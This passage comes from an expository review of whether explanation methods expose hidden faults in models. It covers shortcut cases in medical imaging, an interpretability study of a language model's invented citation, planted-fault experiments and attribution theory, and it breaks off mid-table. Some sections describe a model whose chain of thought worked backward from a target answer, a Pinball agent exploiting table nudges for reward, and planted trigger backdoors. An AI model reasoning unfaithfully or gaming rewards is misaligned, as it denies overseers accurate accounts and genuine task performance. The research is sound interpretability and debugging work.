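where $y$ is 1 if the patient died, $g$ converts the probability of death into log odds, and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve that the training program fits to one feature, such as age, and a doctor can read it as a graph of risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The model used ten pairs, so a doctor would have 56 graphs to look through. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes it as matching the best neural networks from the original project.

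The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. The strange shape of the heart-rate graph led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records listed every normal rate as zero.

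An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deciding how far to raise it takes medical judgement, because few asthmatic patients in the data went without intensive care. The asthmatic patients in the test set received intensive care too, so the repair would probably lower the model's test score and make the dangerous version look better to a developer who checked only that score.

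### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. Closer examination showed that he was reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he couldn't see them. Machine learning researchers now use his name for models that solve a task with an unintended cue, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

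In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small-scale patterns in a picture as a list of statistics and passes them to a linear model. They tested both on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the older classifier.

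The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that passes a model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output. On some of the horse pictures, the two models' heat maps of these scores differed sharply. The network's heat map was brightest on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the people who built the benchmark had not noticed.

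Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. In this case the explanation correctly identified the fault, which the test score had hidden because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

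The model that relied on the tag was not a deep network, but the researchers found a fault in the deep network too. It accepts only square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around an aeroplane this padding is usually plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only with a program that groups similar heat maps, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several quite different ways. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably.

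The same program sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups. The classifier responded to the horse and rider in one group, to hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and to the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such groups to improve the model or the dataset.

The researchers also examined a deep network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. Late in training, its heat maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers watched those games and saw the network steer the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudge the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn. The researchers used the heat maps to choose which games to watch, although anyone who had watched the network play might have noticed the same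 thing.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training data. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise, but even the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

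The likely reason is that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. When the network was tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

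To test this, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
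| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the worse it performed on data from Indiana. The gap disappeared when the training hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, so balancing the training data might fix the problem, although it makes the model look much less accurate. This experiment is stronger evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

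Heat maps played only a small part in finding this fault. They illustrated what outside data had already exposed, and they came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. That network was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Some of its heat maps were brightest on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

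*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), gives explanation a larger role. Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. They had typically taken positive images from one source and negative ones from another, so a network could separate the two using any difference between the sources instead of signs of the disease. This made the three researchers suspicious before they tested anything, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked.

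DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the published ones. They used 408 X-rays positive for Covid-19, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and CheXNet's 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The gap remained when the researchers tried simpler models, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

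The researchers then used explanations to find out which cues the networks relied on. Saliency maps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the density of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

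After tests on outside data showed that something was wrong and explanations suggested which cues were responsible, the researchers confirmed those cues by editing images. When they swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predicted odds of Covid-19 moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources had sat or stood differently.

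DeGrave and colleagues add that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. Their networks' reliance on the patient's position carried over partly to the Spanish data, so some of the performance that held up there was probably spurious too. Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest tubes. Doctors in other hospitals also use them, so a network that relies on the tube may pass an outside test and still fail on untreated patients in the emergency department. Explanations are most useful for finding faults of this kind, which ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

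DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting images the same way the hospital will when it uses the model, and predicting something more directly visible in the image, such as how severe the signs of disease are. The faulty models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of the models for purposes that remain unclear.

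### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Researchers can also find a shortcut without outside data or an explanation. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model that detected fractures in hip X-rays from Mount Sinai with an AUC of 0.78. Models could also identify the scanner almost perfectly from the same images and predict fairly well whether a doctor had marked the scan as urgent. Such facts help predict fractures. A model given only data about how the hospital handled the patient, without the X-ray, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

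To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers built test sets that paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one showing no fracture, from a patient matched as closely as possible on certain features. This matching should make little difference if the model detects fractures directly, but should make the model fail if it relies on a matched feature that merely goes along with fractures. When the researchers matched patients by age and sex, the AUC was 0.76. When they also matched body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing, when they added the scanner, the department, the urgency of the order and other facts about the hospital's procedures.

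The evidence suggests that the model used patient and hospital variables together, although people sometimes describe it as relying on the scanner alone. The model's design also made a shortcut likely. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to describe each X-ray, reduced that description to ten numbers, and trained the fracture classifier on them. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so much of the information that reached the classifier was about the machine.

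They ran the same kind of test on another team's hip-fracture model, from Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model first cropped the X-ray to the hip joint, kept it at a much higher resolution, and was trained on more fractures. Any of these differences may explain why it passed, although the test also had fewer variables to match on. A matched test can only cover variables that the hospital has recorded, while an explanation may draw attention to a copyright tag or a metal token that appears in no database.

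### Why a language model invented a paper

Language models sometimes make fluent but false statements, such as crediting an author with a paper they did not write. To find out why, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Their method, circuit tracing, starts by training a replacement for part of the model. The replacement approximates the original activations using 30 million features, which resemble those a sparse autoencoder produces. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly the active features influence one another and the next word, then discards the weak links. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. It also includes uninterpretable nodes for whatever the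 replacement doesn't reproduce. The researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. A graph of the model's features showed a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

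The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he had not written. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped write the study, the model said it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy question, some of the familiar-name features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model appears to have answered because the name was familiar, even though it had no reliable information about his papers.

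Anyone could have found this error by looking up the paper, but the explanation provided a probable cause, which a list of wrong answers would not have done. It also suggests looking for similar errors in questions about obscure details of famous people. Suppressing the familiar-name features would be a poor fix because it sometimes made the model uncertain about Michael Jordan's sport as well. The explanation is also incomplete. Boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the experiments needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity.

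In another case, the model wrote out a calculation in its chain of thought, but the graph indicated that it had worked backward from a target answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to suspect this.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They estimate that a trained person can see the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it can take longer. They also warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, and they would treat a failure to find problems as only modest evidence that a model was safe.

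### The limits of case reports

The cases prove that accurate models can have serious faults and that people can sometimes find them by examining the model. They do not show how often an examination would succeed. Suppose a hospital applies an explanation method to a new model and sees something suspicious. Let $q$ be the share of such models that are faulty, $d$ the share of faulty models on which the method gives a warning, and $a$ the share of sound models on which it gives one too. The probability that the hospital's model is faulty is then

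$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{dq}{dq + a(1-q)}$$

If one model in five is faulty, and the method gives a warning on 80 per cent of faulty models and 30 per cent of sound ones, a model with a warning has a 40 per cent chance of being faulty. A model without a warning still has a chance of about 7 per cent. These inputs are invented because case reports don't include $d$ or $a$.

Researchers rarely report the faults they miss, because they don't know about them. The aeroplane padding was reported only because a different analysis of the same heat maps caught it later. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the Covid-19 study, told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. The figure of one prompt in four from Lindsey and colleagues is the closest these cases come to a success rate, but it is the share of prompts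 on which the researchers felt they had learned something, not the share of faults they caught.

False alarms are just as hard to count. The low risk for patients with chest pain may be another effect of good treatment, as Caruana and colleagues suspect, or it may be real. The saliency maps in the Covid-19 study also highlighted the diaphragm, which DeGrave and colleagues considered suspicious because radiologists do not usually look there for the disease. That is reasonable, but a model could in principle find a genuine sign there. A developer who investigates a warning and finds nothing wrong is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

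To measure either rate, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can create the faults themselves, for example by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

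## Experiments with image classifiers given deliberate faults

In these experiments, researchers build a known fault into a model and then see whether an explanation reveals it.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Its inputs were features that Google's Inception network computed from the photographs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

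The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two were wrong: the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky, and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

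The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Asking students how the classifier works also prompts them to look for a cue, and the two mistakes already pointed to snow, which 12 students had noticed unaided. The explanations seem to have convinced students of something they had already guessed. Later experiments took up the harder question of whether explanations help when people have no mistakes to go on, or when the fault is less obvious than snow.

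### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can reveal a fault in a model only if the map depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence. They replaced an Inception network's learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each step.

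The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation maps used with CheXNet, both changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the layers, produced almost the same picture no matter how many weights were random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, fell in between. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched the originals.

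In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks had not learned the real connection between images and labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that involves no model at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network, which slides one filter $w$ of three by three weights over an image $x$, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to give an output $l$. Away from the border, its gradient is

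$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform area the values of $a$ are all the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge they change, and the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. The researchers suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in deep networks. A heat map that neatly traces a patient's ribs may therefore look sensible to a radiologist without containing any information about what the network learned.

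The test has drawn serious criticism. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise passes with top marks. Researchers usually compare two maps with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which is near 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

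where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the same patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which the test counts as a strong reaction to the random weights. Gradient maps are notoriously noisy, and that may be part of why they did well.

Binder and colleagues add that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after the randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

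Several of Binder's team helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the test. They prefer to hide the pixels that a map marks as important and see whether the model's output changes, and by that standard their method and guided backpropagation beat plain gradients. But hiding pixels creates odd inputs on which a model may behave erratically. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* from a network that flags insecure code. Deleting the 20 per cent of words that a saliency map rated highest lowered the network's score by 72 per cent, while deleting a random 20 per cent lowered it by 88 per cent. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred copies to keep the images realistic, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

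He and colleagues test explanation methods by deliberately giving a network a fault. They retrain the network gradually until a small planted pattern, the trigger, makes it give a particular answer, and they save copies along the way. If an explanation method is faithful, the share of the trigger that it highlights should grow as the network comes to depend on the trigger. In one example, the correlation between that share and the network's dependence was 0.979 for plain saliency maps and 0.607 for LIME. Methods that did well on such tests were also better at exposing spurious signals.

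Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example on an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). If a method's maps stay much the same after the model's weights are randomised, the method is suspect unless there is a good explanation. Passing the test doesn't show that a method works, because a noisy method can also pass.

### Four faults in three classes

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which explanations reveal which faults. They grouped the faults into those that arise in the data (such as spurious signals or wrong labels), in the model (such as a programming error that resets some of its weights), and at test time (when the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on). They built examples of all of these and tried about fifteen feature attribution methods on them.

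To create the spurious signal, the researchers cut out photographs of birds and dogs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures matched 97 per cent of empty backgrounds to the animal paired with them, so it had clearly learned the background. The maps mostly showed this. Compared with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, the maps from 13 methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, although those from two variants of the gradient scored below 0.1. Scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 under a looser standard based on each method's own map of the empty background.

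The methods failed to reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels and compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map for the same picture from a network trained on its correct label. The maps looked alike for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a picture of a dog labelled "bird" still shows a dog in the middle. Influence functions, which trace predictions to training examples, looked more promising. In a small trial, a reviewer following their ranking would have had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set to find a mislabelled example.

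The test for reset weights repeated the randomisation test on another network. Guided backpropagation, several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and other methods that alter the backward pass barely responded to changes in the higher layers, so they could not reveal a fault in those layers. Binder's objections apply to this result too, though other researchers support it with a mathematical argument.

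To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and to one trained on clothing. The gradient maps looked fairly similar, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.7, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were essentially unrelated. A person comparing the maps by eye would have missed this difference, which a computer can detect immediately.

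The researchers then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most with some experience of machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw a network's predictions for photographs of dogs, along with one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the network was to sell. The five networks, all based on ResNet-50, had to distinguish ten breeds. One was sound and four had faults. In the spurious version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

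Participants firmly rejected the network with a reset layer, the one trained on shuffled labels and the one facing unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited wrong predictions as the reason, and rarely the maps. They were much less sure about the spurious network, whose test pictures had the same scenery as its training pictures. Its median rating was 2 with gradient maps or SmoothGrad (a version that averages out noise) and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the spurious network had a slightly higher mean rating than the sound one, 3.05 against 2.81.

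So the maps contained evidence of the fault, but people were reluctant to act on it while the predictions looked right. Many participants could presumably recognise a beagle, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on explanations in a task they know nothing about. But people in that position would also be less able to tell whether a highlighted region made sense.

### Known signals and unknown ones

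In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She hasn't been told that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the pictures, and the paper examines whether explanations would reveal this to her.

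The researchers trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In the faulty versions, one class of training picture carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. To check that a network $f$ had learned signal $c$ as a sign of class $j$, they computed a spurious score:

$$P\bigl(f(x_c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

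Here $x$ is a picture without the signal and $x_c$ is the same picture with the signal added. The score is the share of pictures that the network switches to class $j$ when the signal is added. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those with scores below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal.

Three measures, each a comparison between maps, capture what an engineer would need. The first asks whether the faulty network's map of a tagged picture highlights the tag and nothing else. The second compares the faulty and normal networks on pictures without the tag, which are all that the engineer has if she does not know about it. If the maps are alike, nothing can alert her. The third compares the two networks on tagged pictures. If those maps are alike, a sound network will look guilty as well. For bone age, the average SSIM scores included these:

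| Signal and method | Map matches the signal (high is good) | Maps alike without the signal (low is good) | Maps alike with the signal (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps revealed the tag reasonably well but not the blur. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms, as expected of a method that picks out sharp edges whether or not the network uses them.

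Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. The figures for gradient maps are weaker support for this conclusion, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb an SSIM of 0.37 means that two maps are only slightly alike, so the maps did differ between the networks. But an engineer who has only one network cannot tell that its map should look different.

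TCAV, which tests for a concept the analyst supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers gave it examples of them, but again not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would inspect, the results for the faulty and normal networks were indistinguishable. Influence functions had a similar limit. They could expose the tag if the engineer started from a tagged picture and noticed that the most influential training pictures were also tagged, but she would be unlikely to do that unless she already suspected a problem.

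The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that they would definitely recommend the model. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group heard that the model might rely on spurious signals and the other did not. A control condition showed predictions without explanations. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
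|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations slightly helped people who had heard nothing about spurious signals, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. No method led this group to reject the model, and only TCAV led people who had heard about spurious signals to reject it. The median rating from people who saw influence functions was the same for every model, so they may not have been able to tell the models apart.

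The paper concludes that these explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user already knows which signal to look for, but can't be relied on to discover an unknown one. The evidence for this is good, but the finding makes the tools less valuable than they might seem. Explanations would be most useful for discovering unknown signals, which is where the methods did worst. Somebody who already suspects the tag can use the spurious score to find out whether the model relies on it, without any explanation, by adding the tag to a few hundred pictures and counting how many answers change.

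These results are consistent with the cases in which researchers did find a fault, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because those researchers were specialists, had time to compare many maps, and in the horse case had a second network whose maps looked different. The experiments suggest that an ordinary user looking at a handful of pictures will rarely find such faults.

### Lists of concepts, and models that people can repair

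One reply is that heat maps are a poor interface. A person has to work out what a bright patch means, but can see the problem at once if the word "beach" appears in a list of features for recognising birds. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, built a repair procedure on this idea. It applies to concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a set of concepts and predict the label from those scores. They tested two types. One has roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words, and the other, PIP-Net, has 100 to 200, each shown as a set of similar image patches.

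The user strikes out the concepts that have no business in the task. Removal alone may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can carry traces of the deleted ones, and because a model that leaned on the background may have little else to go on. So the program retrains the model on adjusted data. It scores every training image for the deleted concepts, then shuffles the labels in a copy of the data, so that "beach" no longer goes with "waterbird". A classifier learns to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pairing of concept scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, and each image gets the weight

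$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A picture of a waterbird on grass, which is rare in the real data, gets a high weight, while one of a waterbird on a beach gets a low weight. The program also blends images of deleted concepts into the low-weight pictures. For example, it may add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label.

Six people used the procedure on two collections of photographs with known spurious signals. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land, as a percentage:

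| Model and data | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | Removal and adjusted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Concepts in words, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Concepts in words, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net a little but hurt the other model considerably. With ordinary retraining, the fault returned, as a model that had lost its background concepts learned "water" and "bamboo" instead. Adjusted retraining improved the worst group in all four cases, but the results vary a good deal between runs. The 51.9 result has a standard deviation of 16.2, and reweighting without the blended images did slightly better in that case, at 55.6.

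This is encouraging evidence that people can act on an explanation when it comes in the right form. It is weaker evidence that they would find a fault unprompted, because the instructions told all six users to look for spurious concepts. Users also cannot remove a fault that is missing from the list of concepts, and a vocabulary of beaks, wings and beaches has no entry for a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

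An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that users need not be specialists. A text classifier that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94 per cent on its own test set but 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on features such as email headers and authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning were asked to find bad words using LIME explanations and mark them for deletion. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the outside pages, which the workers did not know existed.

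Models designed to be interpretable can also expose a planted signal. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers wrote "CXR-ROOM1" on the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, then trained a model on the images. The text appeared clearly in the model's global explanation for an enlarged heart. It also appeared faintly in the explanation for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not tagged that condition. The two conditions tend to occur together, so the model had come to associate the tag with both.

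The newest tools automate the search for faults. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language model that can also read images to propose which visual attribute a classifier depends on, test the idea and revise it. On 130 object-recognition models, each built with a planted dependency, the agent did better than versions that could not revise their ideas. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for descriptions that raise a classifier's output, without needing the training data or the activations. It found that a ResNet-50's "snorkel" class often responds to water, waves or sea animals.

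Such tools could change the problem from discovering an unknown signal to checking hundreds of candidates. But they can only test the signals they generate, and false alarms add up. Testing 200 harmless signals with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce about ten warnings for people to investigate.

### From small classifiers to current systems

The networks in Adebayo's two debugging studies had 6 to 50 layers and classified images, in most cases into ten classes or fewer. The SSIM scores shouldn't be used to predict results for current language models, for which researchers mostly use other kinds of explanation, such as sparse autoencoders and chains of thought. Adebayo and colleagues limit their findings to images.

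Model size may not be the main obstacle, since He and colleagues found that the complexity of the data affected the faithfulness of explanations more than the complexity of the model did. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) applied the experimental design to audio in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They controlled which sounds occurred together in the training data and looked for patterns that recurred across many explanations. They could reliably uncover the shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to detect applause. Lapuschkin's team also found the aeroplane padding by grouping explanations, which may be a better way to find unknown faults than looking at maps one by one.

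The planted faults were simpler than most natural ones. Each faulty network in the 2022 study relied heavily on one signal for one class, while the hip-fracture model at Mount Sinai combined the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. A heat map could not highlight any of these as a patch of the image. The experiments were therefore probably too easy, and explanations would do worse in practice. But they were also too hard in one way, because participants rated a network after a brief look at a few images of dogs, whereas real developers have weeks to examine a model and can edit images, retrain and test again.

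The finding that users need a hypothesis about the fault is the result most likely to hold for larger systems, because it does not depend on how a network is built. TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, and a person needs some idea of what belongs in a map to notice what seems out of place. A system that handles almost any text or image has far more possible faults than a bone-age classifier, so its developers are less likely to have the right one in mind.

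## What mathematics says an explanation cannot establish

The experiments with pasted backgrounds and hospital tags tested explanation methods on only the few models that researchers had built. A mathematical result can cover every model of a given kind, including those not yet trained. Most such results so far concern feature attribution, and they matter to anyone who hopes to use feature attribution to prove or disprove discrimination.

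### The Shapley formula

SHAP reveals the features of an input one at a time and gives each feature its average effect on the expected output. For feature $j$ the score is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The large bracket is the change in expected output when $j$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

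Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, single out two properties of such scores. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, a set of inputs chosen for comparison:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together imply that feature $j$, with function $f_j$, must score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.

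The usual version of SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not have both. Users often prefer SHAP and integrated gradients because of these guarantees, but Bilodeau and colleagues use the same guarantees to prove these methods' limits.

### Credit for a postcode that the model never reads

The formula does not specify what $v(S)$ should be when some features are unknown. Suppose a lender's data contain two features, income and postcode, each recorded as 0 or 1. The two are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The model outputs the income value and ignores postcode. An applicant has a 1 for both, so the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average.

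One way to handle an absent feature is to replace it with values drawn from the data independently of the known features. Another is to condition on the known features, using only values that occur with them. With the second method, someone who knows that the applicant's postcode is 1 can infer that the income is also 1.

| Known features | $v(S)$, replacing independently | $v(S)$, conditioning |
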